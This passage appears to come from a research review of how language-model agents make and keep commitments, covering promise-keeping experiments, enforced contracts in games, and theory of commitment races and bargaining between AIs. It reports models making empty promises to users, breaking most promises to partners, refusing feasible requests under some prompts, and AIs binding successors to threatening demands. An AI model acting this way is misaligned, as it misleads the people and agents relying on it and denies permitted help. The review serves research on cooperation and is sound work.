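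Tools reduced the problem, but 14.8% of replies still failed when the small models had a scheduler. Even excluding replies that mainly asked the user for more details, 7.6% of the promises that needed the scheduler came from models that never used it.

Tang and colleagues compared three remedies:

- **Stating the facts.** A short paragraph told the model when it would run and what it could remember. This cut the failure rate from 45.9% to 25.0% where there were no tools, and made no difference where there was a scheduler.
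- **Giving instructions.** The prompt told the model to promise only what it had already arranged. This lowered the rate by 40.6 percentage points where there were no tools. But with a scheduler, models refused more requests that they could have met, an increase of 8.8 points.
- **Checking replies.** The checker flagged faulty replies and the model rewrote them. This lowered the rate by 42.5 points without tools and 12.5 points with a scheduler, where refusals rose by only 0.8 points. The rewritten replies withdrew the promise instead of carrying it out.

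These failures involve promises to users, but an empty promise would be just as useless to another agent. The failures have little to do with conflicting goals, since a model could rank every outcome consistently and still be wrong about whether it will be running tomorrow. Before relying on such a promise, a partner can easily check the agent's list of tools to see whether the agent could keep it. A promise that an agent could keep but might not is harder to check, because the partner has to predict the agent's choice.

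### Talk that steadies play

Non-binding messages may still make agents more predictable. In *Communication Enhances LLMs' Stability in Strategic Thinking*, Lorè and Heydari (2026) had small models with 7 to 9 billion parameters play a ten-round Prisoner's Dilemma. In half the conditions, the two agents exchanged a one-sentence message before each move. The instructions warned the agents that messages were not binding and should be read with caution.

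For each combination of model and setting, the researchers ran 100 games and averaged the cooperation rate in each of the ten rounds. They fitted a smooth curve to these averages and measured how far the averages deviated from it. Messages made play steadier in 20 of 24 combinations, significantly in 17. The effect was largest for the models that were least steady without them. When the prompt described a business setting, the typical deviation for Qwen 2.5 fell from 0.41 to less than 0.01.

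This measure does not track whether agents honoured their messages or cooperated. A population that defects in every round gets a perfect score. It also does not measure consistency between runs. With the randomness in the models' output switched off, every game in a given condition went the same way. Yet without messages, Qwen 2.5 scored as highly unsteady in five of the six settings, probably because it switched back and forth between cooperating and defecting. A partner could have predicted that pattern perfectly after seeing one game.

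Messages did not always make agents steadier. Without randomness, they made Falcon 3 much less steady when the prompt described a social setting. When 50 agents played in a network and could send only a single word, Qwen 2.5 and Gemma 2 were less steady with messages than without them in at least one type of network. Lorè and Heydari suggest that one word carries too little meaning for agents to form shared conventions.

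### Apologies and what follows them

In *From Apology to Action*, Ufeoshi, Di Stefano and colleagues (2026) tested whether four models cooperate after apologizing for a breach and promising to do better. They told pairs of agents running on the same model how the previous round of a Prisoner's Dilemma had ended. Each agent decided whether to apologize, in at most 30 words, and gave a reason such as remorse or repairing trust. After seeing each other's decisions, both chose whether to cooperate in the next round.

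Apologies were a poor guide to how the models behaved. Mistral Large 3 apologized after its opponent had exploited it, then kept defecting even when the opponent cooperated. Claude Opus 4.8 apologized even after both sides had cooperated.

In a second experiment, an agent could attach compensation to its apology. An agent that defected against a cooperator received a penalty of 0, while its victim received 10. The defector could offer to take on 4 of those points, which would make the penalties 4 and 6. After a one-sided defection, apologies with compensation from GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro led to mutual cooperation, but those from Claude and Mistral did not.

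This offer resembles the amends that worked so well against random slips in the repeated game, where the offender made a real sacrifice by accepting a payoff of 0 for one round, and the relationship continued. In this experiment, the compensation changed only the figures that Ufeoshi and colleagues showed to the agents, and the experiment ended after the next move, so the offender gave up little and neither side had a future relationship to protect.

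## Do enforceable contracts work better for language-model agents, and for which ones?

An agent that announces a plan or apologizes for a breach can still do as it likes afterwards. Under an enforced contract, software makes the payment when it falls due, so the agent can no longer choose whether to pay. Several research teams have tested whether language models do better with such contracts.

### A board game with delayed payments

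*Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts*, by Wyse, Bustos and colleagues, describes a game for two players, Red and Blue, on a board of 16 squares. Both start in the same corner and try to reach the opposite one. Seven squares are red, seven are blue, and two corners are green. Entering a square costs one chip of that square's colour. Each player has two green chips, and Red's other chips are all red and Blue's are all blue. A player who reaches the goal gets 20 points plus 5 for every chip left over, and a player who doesn't gets nothing. If both take a shortest route, they score 140 points between them.

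In the main version of the game, players can't swap chips, but each can promise to pay for some of the other's later moves and decides whether to pay when the move comes. Paying lowers a player's score by 5 points, so a player who no longer needs help gains a little by breaking its promise. Its partner may then get stuck and lose its whole score.

The researchers used 80 boards. Both players could finish alone on 20 of them, each needed exactly two chips from the other on another 20, and only Blue needed help on the remaining 40. Each of six models played against a copy of itself. In the prompt, the researchers told each model that it was selfish and should cooperate only if it would strictly benefit.

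In some games, the players could first negotiate a contract, with up to eight turns to agree. There were three kinds:

- **Tile contract.** The players agree which squares each will pay for. A judge model turns the agreement into a structured list, both players confirm it, and software then transfers the chips automatically. A player who has run out of the promised chips scores 0.
- **Points contract.** The players agree how many points, up to 20, each will give the other on reaching the goal. Software transfers the points at the end.
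- **Plain-language contract.** The players agree on squares, as in the tile contract, but nobody writes a list. The judge rereads the whole negotiation at every move and decides whether the agreement covers it. If it does, software transfers the chip.

The first column of figures below shows how often each model broke its promises to pay when there was no contract. The other columns show the two players' joint score as a share of the maximum, averaged over all 80 boards.

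| Model | Promises broken | No contract | Tile | Points | Plain language |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Claude Haiku 4.5** | 1% | 0.91 | 0.93 | 0.89 | 0.79 |
| **Llama 4 Maverick** | 13% | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.99 | 0.77 |
| **GPT-4.1** | 23% | 0.72 | 0.88 | 0.73 | 0.76 |
| **Qwen3-235B** | 39% | 0.66 | 0.90 | 0.69 | 0.81 |
| **Llama 4 Scout** | 53% | 0.84 | 0.83 | 0.85 | 0.80 |
| **Qwen3-30B** | 94% | 0.52 | 0.82 | 0.53 | 0.60 |
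| **Average score** | | 0.77 | 0.89 | 0.78 | 0.75 |

### Which models gained

The tile contract raised the average score from 0.77 to 0.89, and almost all of that gain came from GPT-4.1 and the two Qwen models, which had the lowest scores without a contract. How often a model broke its promises predicts its gain less well than its score without a contract does. Llama 4 Scout broke 53% of its promises and gained nothing, while GPT-4.1 broke 23% and gained 0.16.

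Players lost no points for making contracts in this experiment. The average score rose by 0.12 on a maximum of 140 points, or about 8 points per player, so a tile contract would still be worth making on average if it took less than that from each player. The gain was 21 points per player for Qwen3-30B. For Claude Haiku 4.5, which almost always kept its word anyway, it was between 1 and 2 points, which could easily be noise.

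The points contract made little difference overall. It gave each player a reason to help the other finish, but left every payment along the way to the player's discretion. Software enforced both contracts, so enforcement alone doesn't explain the tile contract's success. The tile contract also succeeded because it covered the payments that players were tempted to withhold. In a second version of the game, players swapped chips on the spot, so they had no delayed payments to withhold, and the tile contract raised the average score by only 0.03.

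Pairing different models shows more directly how a contract can help an honest agent with an unreliable partner. GPT-4.1 played Qwen3-30B on boards where each needed the other, and the Red player always opened the negotiations.

| Pairing | No contract | Tile contract |
|---|---|---|
| **GPT-4.1 as Red, Qwen3-30B as Blue** | 0 and 8 points | 54 and 47 points |
| **Qwen3-30B as Red, GPT-4.1 as Blue** | 52 and 3 points | 65 and 49 points |

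As Red, Qwen3-30B let GPT-4.1 pay for its moves and then kept only 6 of its 102 promises. The contract made breaking those promises impossible, and both models ended up with more points. When GPT-4.1 played Red, it kept 78% of its promises to Claude Haiku 4.5, which kept all of its own, but only 27% of its promises to Qwen3-30B, which kept none.

### Why plain language did worse than no contract

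On boards where each player needed the other, both players finished in 79% of games with a tile contract, 61% with no contract and 46% with a plain-language contract. The judge doesn't seem to have caused the low rate with plain-language contracts, since only three of the 1,155 moves it approved fell outside the agreement. However, checking approved moves can't show whether it wrongly refused others.

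Tile and plain-language contracts also covered about the same number of squares, roughly 2.6 per game, but the two players needed four chips from each other in total, so they usually had to make further promises during play to cover the rest. Players with a tile contract proposed 3.0 such arrangements per game and accepted 1.4, while players with a plain-language contract proposed 1.4 and accepted 0.7. When players with a plain-language contract declined to trade, they cited the existing contract as the reason 94% of the time, compared with 74% for players with a tile contract.

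Wyse and colleagues conclude that models with a plain-language contract rely on it too much and stop looking for the other help they need. A likely reason is that missing squares are easy to spot in a list but have to be worked out from a long conversation. So a vague agreement may be worse than none, because without a contract it is at least clear that a player still has to bargain.

Each model played each board once, except GPT-4.1, which played each board five times. The ranking of contracts stayed the same with the extra runs, but the share of GPT-4.1's plain-language games in which both players finished changed by 10 percentage points. The gap between 61% and 46% comes from only 20 boards, so its exact size is uncertain.

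### Who gets the better terms

On boards where only Blue needed help, the tile contract raised Blue's average score by 68% and left Red's about the same. Red could have charged for its help, but the two players promised each other the same number of squares in 49% of these contracts. Points contracts were much more lopsided. In one negotiation between two copies of GPT-4.1, Red demanded 20 points for its help, settled for 18, and promised none of its own. So the form of a contract affects what agents ask for, even when their bargaining positions are the same.

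What the players know about each other also matters. Normally both could see each other's position, chips and best route. When the researchers hid this information from GPT-4.1, Red's average net gain from points contracts on these boards fell from 12.9 points to 5.1, presumably because Red could no longer tell how badly Blue needed help. Transparency may help an agent prove that it is bound by a commitment, but here it also made Blue give up more points for Red's help.

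### Contracts compared with other arrangements

In *CoopEval*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared contracts with three other ways of supporting cooperation in four games, including the Prisoner's Dilemma and a three-player game in which players contribute to a shared pool. The six models were Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B and two versions of Gemini 3 Flash, one with reasoning and one without. They ran every combination of models three times and prompted each model to maximize its own points.

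With **repetition**, the same players had an 80% chance of meeting again after each round and saw the last three rounds. With **reputation**, they met new partners each round and saw those partners' records. With **mediation**, a player could let a mediator choose its move, knowing in advance how the mediator would act depending on who else had delegated. With **contracts**, players agreed on payments that depended on their moves. For mediation and contracts, each model proposed a design, and the players voted on which to use.

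In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a contract of this kind can discourage defection by making a player who defects pay the one who cooperated. A mediator can do the same by cooperating for both players if both delegate to it, and defecting for a player who delegates alone.

The table shows average payoffs across the four games, on a scale where 0 is the payoff when everyone defects and 1 is the payoff when everyone cooperates. The last column comes from a simulation in which models that earned more became more common. This simulation was not possible for reputation.

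| Arrangement | Equal mix of models | After successful models spread |
|---|---|---|
| **None** | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| **Reputation, with records of partners' earlier partners** | 0.23 | |
| **Reputation, with partners' records only** | 0.32 | |
| **Repetition** | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| **Mediation** | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| **Contracts** | 0.80 | 1.00 |

Tewolde and colleagues prove that all four arrangements can support full cooperation among rational players, given enough information about the past and, where play is repeated, a high enough chance of another round. The differences in the first column therefore depend on how well the models used each arrangement. Binding arrangements did best, but repetition did nearly as well once the weaker models had become rare, so capable models that expect to meet again may have little need for a contract. With reputation, more information made cooperation less common.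 The researchers suggest this may be because models handle long histories badly.

Under contracts, Gemini 3 Flash had an average score of 1.14 without reasoning and 1.06 with it, followed by GPT-5.2 at 0.83, Qwen3-30B at 0.78, Claude Sonnet 4.5 at 0.56 and GPT-4o at 0.45. A score above 1 means the model got more than it would have from full cooperation, for instance because its partners paid it.

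Claude's low score came mostly from the shared-pool game, where it averaged 0.85 points, less than the 1 point each player gets when nobody contributes. The models as a group averaged 1.44 out of a possible 1.5 in that game, so contracts probably moved points from Claude to the others. Claude's figure is very uncertain (±0.62), but it illustrates how a contract can secure cooperation and still be a bad deal for one party.

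### Being told that the other side is bound

In *GT-HARMBENCH*, Cobben, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested commitments in 1,535 realistic scenarios, most with high stakes. In one scenario, two defence ministers each decide whether to limit autonomous weapons or speed up their deployment. Without any intervention, the six models in this part of the study chose the best outcome for the two sides together 62% of the time.

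The researchers then added a few sentences to each scenario. In the "contracts" condition, the added sentences said that the other party had signed a binding agreement to take the cooperative action. This raised the rate by only 3 percentage points, the smallest gain of the five conditions. The contract bound only the other party, so it had the same weakness as an unconditional promise in the Prisoner's Dilemma.

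The result was worse in scenarios based on Chicken, a game in which two drivers head towards each other. Each driver's best outcome is to go straight while the other swerves, and the worst outcome for both is a crash. When each model read that the other had bound itself to swerve, both often went straight, and crashes rose from 6% to 38%. A real contract would have prevented this by forcing at least one driver to swerve. Both models remained free to choose, so the experiment tested how models respond to news of a commitment, not how well commitments work.

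Another condition described penalties for both sides, which is closer to a mutual commitment. It did at least as well as the one-sided contract. The largest gain, 31 points, came from telling the model that a respected mediator had recommended the cooperative action. Unlike the mediators in Tewolde and colleagues' experiment, this one only gave advice. But the advice was about what the model should do, whereas the one-sided contract described only what the partner would do.

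### Does a contract replace consistency?

An enforced contract can replace consistent promise-keeping, at least for the acts it covers. Under the tile contract, Qwen3-30B still broke 94% of the promises it made outside the contract, the same rate as before. Its joint score nevertheless rose from 0.52 to 0.82, because the most important payments no longer depended on the model keeping its promises.

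Agents still have to draft a suitable contract, which muddled agents can find difficult. In a negotiation that Wyse and colleagues reproduce, two copies of GPT-4.1 played on a board where neither could finish alone. Red first offered a red chip for a blue square. Blue replied that it could reach the goal without help, but in the same message demanded two red chips that it said it needed. Blue may have been bluffing or confused. After Blue found several errors in Red's proposals, they eventually agreed that each would pay for three of the other's moves.

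Agents also have to act sensibly once the contract or mediator is in place. Tewolde and colleagues found cases where GPT-4o recognized that one action, such as delegating to the mediator, was best whatever the others did, but then picked an action at random to "stay unpredictable". An arrangement that agents can decline does not prevent them from failing to act on their own conclusions in this way. GPT-4o and Qwen3-30B often failed to delegate to the mediator that had won the vote, which is one reason mediation scored lower than contracts in the mixed group.

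In *Get It Cooperating* (Yan, Jiang and colleagues, 2024), four GPT-4 agents gathered apples on a grid for up to 20 rounds. Apples grew back faster near other apples, so stripping an area left fewer for everyone later. Under the contract, an agent that took an apple from a sparse area had to pay the others, and the agents chose the size of the payment. Contracts raised the total harvest by 33%, and the apples lasted 18 rounds on average instead of 13, though the researchers ran each condition only five times.

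Several times, GPT-4 agents proposed or accepted a contract against taking nearby apples, then took them and paid the penalty. This resembles the Philippine savers who opened commitment accounts and then defaulted. Yan and colleagues describe the agents' behavior as poor play, though it would make sense if an apple was worth more than the penalty. Agents based on GPT-3 and Claude 2 rarely had this problem because they turned down more contracts. Giving the agents more choices, such as whom to contract with and for how long, made their results worse.

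Enforcement therefore mainly reduces the work of carrying out the terms, and agents must still agree on good ones. A consistent ranking of outcomes should help them do that, but so should skill at arithmetic and planning. These experiments can't separate the effects of consistency and skill, because an agent that signs a bad contract may have inconsistent preferences or may have miscounted its chips.

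### Measuring coherence and commitment in the same agents

A direct test would measure both an agent's coherence and how easily it can make a credible commitment. Two studies have done part of this. Wyse and colleagues measured promise consistency and the benefit of contracts in the same six models, and got the mixed result described above. Shi and colleagues did something similar for unenforced announcements and found that the models with the most consistent answers did not keep their word more often.

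Cobben and colleagues measured run-to-run consistency and responses to commitments. When they ran 13 models five times on a sample of scenarios, 92% of the answers matched the model's most common choice. But that figure is an average over models, so it can't show whether the more consistent models made better use of commitments.

The largest gap in the evidence concerns preference coherence. The studies that looked for cycles in models' rankings, or compared rungs of a ladder, did not offer the models contracts. Wyse's and Tewolde's teams did not test whether the models' choices fit a single ranking.

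Combining results from separate studies can't fill this gap, because few models appear in both the coherence studies and the contract experiments. For example, Ajayi and colleagues measured the coherence of Claude Opus 4.6 and the GPT-5.4 family, but neither contract experiment included them. Models also differ in skill, training and generosity as well as coherence, and six models are too few to separate these effects.

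The same model can break its commitments at very different rates in different studies. Qwen3-30B broke 29% of its announcements in Shi and colleagues' one-shot games, the lowest rate of nine models, but 94% of its promises in the board game, the highest rate of six. Llama 4 Maverick's rate was 98% in the restaurant game and 13% in the board game. The prompts, the stakes and perhaps the exact model versions differed, so a model's rate in one setting is a poor guide to its behavior in another.

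A better experiment would start with one model and change only its coherence. Researchers could vary the randomness of its output, which alters run-to-run consistency, or train one version to have cyclic preferences over contract terms and another to rank them consistently. They would need to check that all versions were equally good at finding routes across the game board. They could then measure how long each version takes to agree on a contract and how large a penalty its partner demands before trusting it.

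## When does a greater power to commit lead to threats and deadlock?

The contracts in those experiments required both sides to agree, but an agent can also use a commitment device against its partner. Instead of writing a program that pays Column for cooperating, it could write one that attacks if Column refuses a demand. If Column can read the program, it has as much reason to believe this threat as it would a promise of payment.

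*Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory* (2023) argues that conditional commitments solve problems like the Prisoner's Dilemma, where everyone agrees which outcome to aim for. They work less well when several outcomes are efficient and each side prefers a different one.

### Two demands that don't fit together

Suppose Row and Column both want 100 hours on a supercomputer, and will fight if they can't agree. Each has an even chance of winning all the hours but loses the equivalent of 40 by fighting, so each expects a fight to yield the equivalent of 0.5 × 100 − 40 = 10 hours. Column can demand 50 hours or 70. Row can insist on at least 50 or take whatever Column leaves.

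| | Column demands 50 | Column demands 70 |
|---|---|---|
| **Row insists on 50** | 50, 50 | 10, 10 |
| **Row takes what is left** | 50, 50 | 30, 70 |

If Row locks in its 50 and Column sees this in time, Column does best to ask for 50. If Column locks in 70 first and Row sees it, Row does best to take 30. If each locks in its demand before seeing the other's, both get 10. The Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group that studies conflict between AI systems, gives a similar example in its April 2026 research agenda, in which two AIs each bind a successor to demand 60% of a resource and neither can verify the other's move until it is too late.

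Column's demand for 70 may be a sensible gamble. If Row gives way with probability *q*, Column expects 70*q* + 10(1 − *q*) = 10 + 60*q* hours from demanding 70. Demanding 50 guarantees it 50 hours, so it should demand 70 when *q* is above two thirds. At *q* = 0.8, demanding 70 gives it an average of 58 hours but leads to a fight one time in five.

### The race to commit first

Kokotajlo (2019), in *The Commitment Races problem*, calls agents that choose purely by expected consequences both bullies and cowards. They threaten anyone who seems likely to give in without retaliating, and they give in to credible threats unless their reputation matters enough to them. The agent that commits first can therefore largely control the one that commits later. In the game of Chicken, the first driver to throw out the steering wheel wins, but if both drivers throw theirs out, they crash.

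An agent moves "first" here if it commits before it learns what the others have committed to, even if they committed earlier. All the agents would benefit from learning more before they commit, but each gains by committing while it still knows little.

Two AIs may clash even if both have good intentions. Kokotajlo imagines two advanced AIs that each resolve to punish bullies but define bullying by different rules of fair division. One uses Nash's rule, which maximizes the product of the two sides' gains, while the other uses the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, which gives each side the same fraction of the most it could gain.

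Suppose Row can use only 60 of the 100 hours, Column can use them all, and neither gets anything without a deal. Nash's rule gives each of them 50 hours. The Kalai–Smorodinsky rule gives Row 37.5 and Column 62.5, so each gets 62.5% of the most it could use. If Row follows Nash's rule and Column follows the other, they claim a total of 112.5 hours when only 100 are available, and each considers the other a bully.

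### Replies to the race

One objection is that people rarely carry out devastating threats, so AIs may not either. Kokotajlo answers that a person can't summon a lifelong vow of revenge at will, whereas an AI might only need to change its code. AIs might also care less about their reputations. Kokotajlo says he holds the claims in the post weakly.

Another objection is that a very capable AI would see the danger and avoid it. *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (2025) argued this, but its author reported a potentially fatal flaw within days. The author still hoped to stop small overlaps between demands from escalating into disaster.

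A reader's comment on DiGiovanni's bargaining model shows how that could work. Suppose both sides commit to taking 51% of a pie. Each destroys anything the other takes above 49%, plus another half a point of the other's share for every point its own share falls short of 51. Both end up with 47%, because 49 − 0.5 × (51 − 47) = 47. Together they lose 6% of the pie.

Conditional commitments look like a more direct remedy. Row could demand 60% but back down if it verifies that Column has locked in an incompatible demand. But the Center on Long-Term Risk points out that Column could exploit this by locking in a high demand, so Row may prefer an unconditional commitment.

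DiGiovanni argues in *Taboo “equilibrium”* that waiting to see Column's program has the same drawback, because Column can include a clause that demands more if Row looked before choosing its own program. DiGiovanni also doubts that capable agents will settle on compatible demands just by reasoning in similar ways, because two agents can share a decision theory and still differ in how they model the problem or what evidence they have.

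### DiGiovanni's model of bargaining

DiGiovanni's 2026 model divides bargaining into two phases, before and after the time *T* when both agents first know which single program the other has committed to. After *T*, the agents follow their programs in reporting their demands and what they will do if talks fail. They then either split the resource or carry out their fallback plans, which may mean fighting.

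Before *T*, each agent can take three kinds of action:

- **Commit.** An agent can restrict its future program, for instance by ruling out any share below half, and leave the other details until it knows more. It can also hand its remaining decisions to a successor.
- **Open or close an information channel.** An agent can choose whether to learn about the other's commitments, perhaps through a server that both trust. If Row closes its channel, Column gains less from locking in a high demand, because Row won't see it in time to give way. But if both close their channels, neither will notice that their demands clash.
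- **Prepare.** An agent can think further or develop better ways to commit.

One program in the model tries to prove that the other side would eventually accept its demands. If it finds a proof, it demands everything. Otherwise it accepts no less than half and fights if the two sides disagree. Like DUPOC, it acts on a proof about the other program, but it uses the proof to exploit a partner that gives in.

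The model only requires agents to weigh the likely consequences of their commitments. They don't have to maximize expected utility, so the model also covers agents that don't rank some options against each other.

The model also does not assume a Nash equilibrium, because agents may not know each other well enough to reach one. Their past behaviour in smaller, safer deals may be a poor guide to how they will act in larger, riskier ones, and an agent that finds out more before committing may get worse terms. The outcome in which Row and Column get 10 hours each is not an equilibrium, since either would gain by changing only its own choice. Considering only equilibria would therefore rule out this failure.

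DiGiovanni's model also leaves out reputation, because it has only two agents, and assumes that every commitment is fully credible and that neither side has private information.

### Two reasons why rational agents fight

Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, asks why states fight when war is costly for both sides. Suppose two states are dividing $100. War costs each of them $20 and gives each an even chance of winning the whole sum, so fighting is worth an average of $30 to each. Both would do better with any split that gives each more than $30. Fearon finds two main reasons why they might still fail to reach such a deal.

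First, a state may be unable to **commit** to keeping the deal. Suppose two states, Row and Column, have $100 to divide this year and another $100 next year. A war now would decide who gets both sums, at a cost of $20 to each side. Column has an 80% chance of winning now, but only a 30% chance next year. Attacking now is worth 0.8 × 200 − 20 = $140 to Column. If Column waits, it can get at most $100 this year. Next year Row will need to offer it only what it could get by fighting then, which is 0.3 × 100 − 20 = $10. Waiting is therefore worth at most $110, so Column attacks even if Row offers it everything this year.

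If Row could bind itself to give Column $50 next year as well, Column would get $150 and keep the peace. Row would get $50, compared with $20 from a war. Here a greater power to commit prevents a war. Fearon also considers disputes over things that states can't divide, such as a throne, but Powell (2006) argues that these are commitment problems too.

The second reason is **private information**, combined with an incentive to misrepresent it. If each state is sure it would win, war looks worth $80 to each, and no division of $100 can satisfy both. They could correct these estimates by sharing what they know, but each gains by exaggerating its strength or willingness to fight. In July 1914, Russia warned Germany that it would not tolerate military action against Serbia. German leaders had expected "some blustering" from Russia, and the warnings hardly changed their minds.

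Sometimes a state can't reveal its strength without reducing it. Before the war of 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain that they could defeat Japan, while Japan's chief of staff thought Japan had an even chance of winning. Japan could not explain how it planned to win without making the plan less likely to work.

### Disclosing a secret on conditions

DiGiovanni and Clifton (2023) study a similar problem in *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure*. A country has a strong army, but also a weak point in one of two places. It could let its rival's inspectors confirm the army's strength, but they would also find the weak point.

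Suppose the rival gains 10 points from a sneak attack in the right place and loses 20 from one in the wrong place. Guessing would lose it 5 points on average, so it doesn't attack. After an inspection, it would know where to strike. The strong country may therefore refuse the inspection, and the rival, thinking the country is probably weak, makes an offer so low that they go to war.

A conditional device lets the inspectors in only if the rival's device commits the rival to the agreed split and to no sneak attack. If the rival submits any other device, the country reveals nothing and punishes the rival. DiGiovanni and Clifton prove that such devices can support every efficient outcome in which each player gets at least as much as it would under the harshest punishment.

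An agent that shares its code may reveal its secrets along with its commitments. DiGiovanni and Clifton suggest keeping the two in separate modules, or having copies of the agents inspect each other inside a sealed system that deletes its contents if any copy tries to leak a secret. No current AI system or human institution has the transparency and commitment ability that their theory requires, according to DiGiovanni and Clifton. The agents would still have to agree on which efficient outcome to aim for.

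### When the power to simulate does harm

*Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players* (Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2023) examines what happens when one player can pay to simulate the other and see its move in advance. In the main example, Alice can entrust $100,000 to an AI from a company called Bobble. If the AI cooperates, it earns $50,000, which Alice and Bobble share equally. If it defects, Bobble takes all $150,000. Alice expects the AI to defect, so she keeps her money.

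If Alice can simulate the AI for $7,000, there is a better equilibrium in which the AI defects only 7% of the time. Alice simulates it five times out of six and otherwise trusts it blindly. She gains $16,250 on average and Bobble gains $25,000.

In other games, simulation leaves both players worse off. Suppose two founders can start a business worth 100 points to each. One of them protects her share with a four-letter password, and the other won't try to guess it because a wrong guess means jail. If he could easily simulate her choice of password, he would steal the money. She would foresee this and refuse to join, so each would miss out on 100 points.

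Simulation can also hurt the player who can simulate. In a game like Chicken, a driver who always simulates the other will swerve if the other plans to go straight, so the other driver can win by planning to go straight. Legibility can make demands credible in the same way, because an agent gains more from locking in a high demand when its partner is sure to see it.

In *Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation* (Kovařík and Conitzer, 2024), the simulator learns only the probabilities of the other player's moves. This weaker form of simulation no longer helps both players in every trust game. But it can help when cooperation depends on some privacy. For example, a simulator can know that someone picks a password at random without learning the password.

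### Making failure less costly

A *safe Pareto improvement* changes how agents bargain so that none of them does worse, and usually all do better, whatever strategies they started with. In one version, the agents keep their demands but agree that if those demands clash, they will simulate a war and honour the result instead of fighting.

Suppose Row and Column each lose 5 hours by running a simulation, and the winner gets the 100 hours. If Row insists on 50 and Column on 70, each now expects 0.5 × 100 − 5 = 45 hours instead of 10, and they don't have to agree on whether 50 or 70 was fair. If their demands are compatible, nothing changes.

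Another version is a *surrogate goal*. Row builds a successor that also cares about something Row considers worthless, such as a particular file. If the successor gives in to threats against the file as readily as to other threats, a blackmailer can threaten the file instead. If the blackmailer then carries out the threat, Row loses nothing it originally valued.

The most important limit of safe Pareto improvements is that making failure less harmful can encourage higher demands. Let *q* be the probability Column assigns to Row giving way. With a simulated war, Column expects 70*q* + 45(1 − *q*) = 45 + 25*q* hours from demanding 70, which is more than 50 if *q* is above 20%. With a real war, the threshold was 67%. So if *q* is 40%, the simulated war leads Column to demand 70 hours instead of 50. Row then gets 30 or 45 hours instead of 50, so it may refuse to take part.

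The Center on Long-Term Risk therefore considers rules that hold an agent to the demand it would have made if its partner had not taken part. Partners may have trouble verifying such a rule, because it concerns what the agent would have done in other circumstances. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2025) studies versions that rely on commitments a partner can verify afterwards.

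Agents might also disagree about which improvement to adopt, which would bring back the original problem. *Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements in open-source bargaining* (Macé, DiGiovanni and Clifton) summarizes a partial solution for agents that are transparent enough to each other. It guarantees each agent at least as much as it would get by giving in completely, which here is 30 hours for Row and 50 for Column. The proof assumes that the agents commit independently, and that they don't expect partners who opt out to bargain harder against those who take part.

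An early commitment can also rule these schemes out. For example, a developer might forbid an AI to change its values without human approval, which would prevent it from adopting a surrogate goal when no human is available. The Center on Long-Term Risk reports, from informal experience, that current models mostly reason poorly about these schemes.

### Does coherence favour mutual commitments?

Preference coherence doesn't favour mutual commitments over one-sided ones. A coherent Column demands 70 hours when it thinks Row is likely enough to give way, and settles for 50 otherwise. Plan consistency makes both threats and promises more credible. If the shopkeeper who threatened a price war always carried out his plans, he would not need a famous temper to make the threat credible.

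Coherence can also prolong a deadlock. Suppose Row has committed to 50 hours and Column to 70, but each has an independent 10% chance of backing down by accident before the fight. Row then averages 15.8 hours and Column 19.4, while two perfectly reliable agents would get 10 each. Accidental slips help both sides here, although they badly damaged cooperation in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma.

Plan consistency helps with safe Pareto improvements, because Column must stick to the demand it would have made if a real war were possible. Time consistency can help when agents will meet again, since a patient agent cares more about future retaliation. Both benefits depend on the partner being able to see what the agent is doing.

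There is little evidence that coherent agents will use their power to commit mainly for mutual benefit. The case for expecting this is strongest in games like the Prisoner's Dilemma, where both sides want the same bargain. When they want different bargains, theory suggests that a greater power to commit can lead to threats and deadlock, though commitment races between AIs are still a prediction based on models and thought experiments.

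The experiments on language models are more relevant to the form of a commitment than to coherence. Tewolde and colleagues' contracts, which set terms for everyone, worked well. In Cobben and colleagues' version of Chicken, news of one-sided commitments led to more crashes. Neither team let models lock in rival demands or compared more and less coherent versions of the same model.
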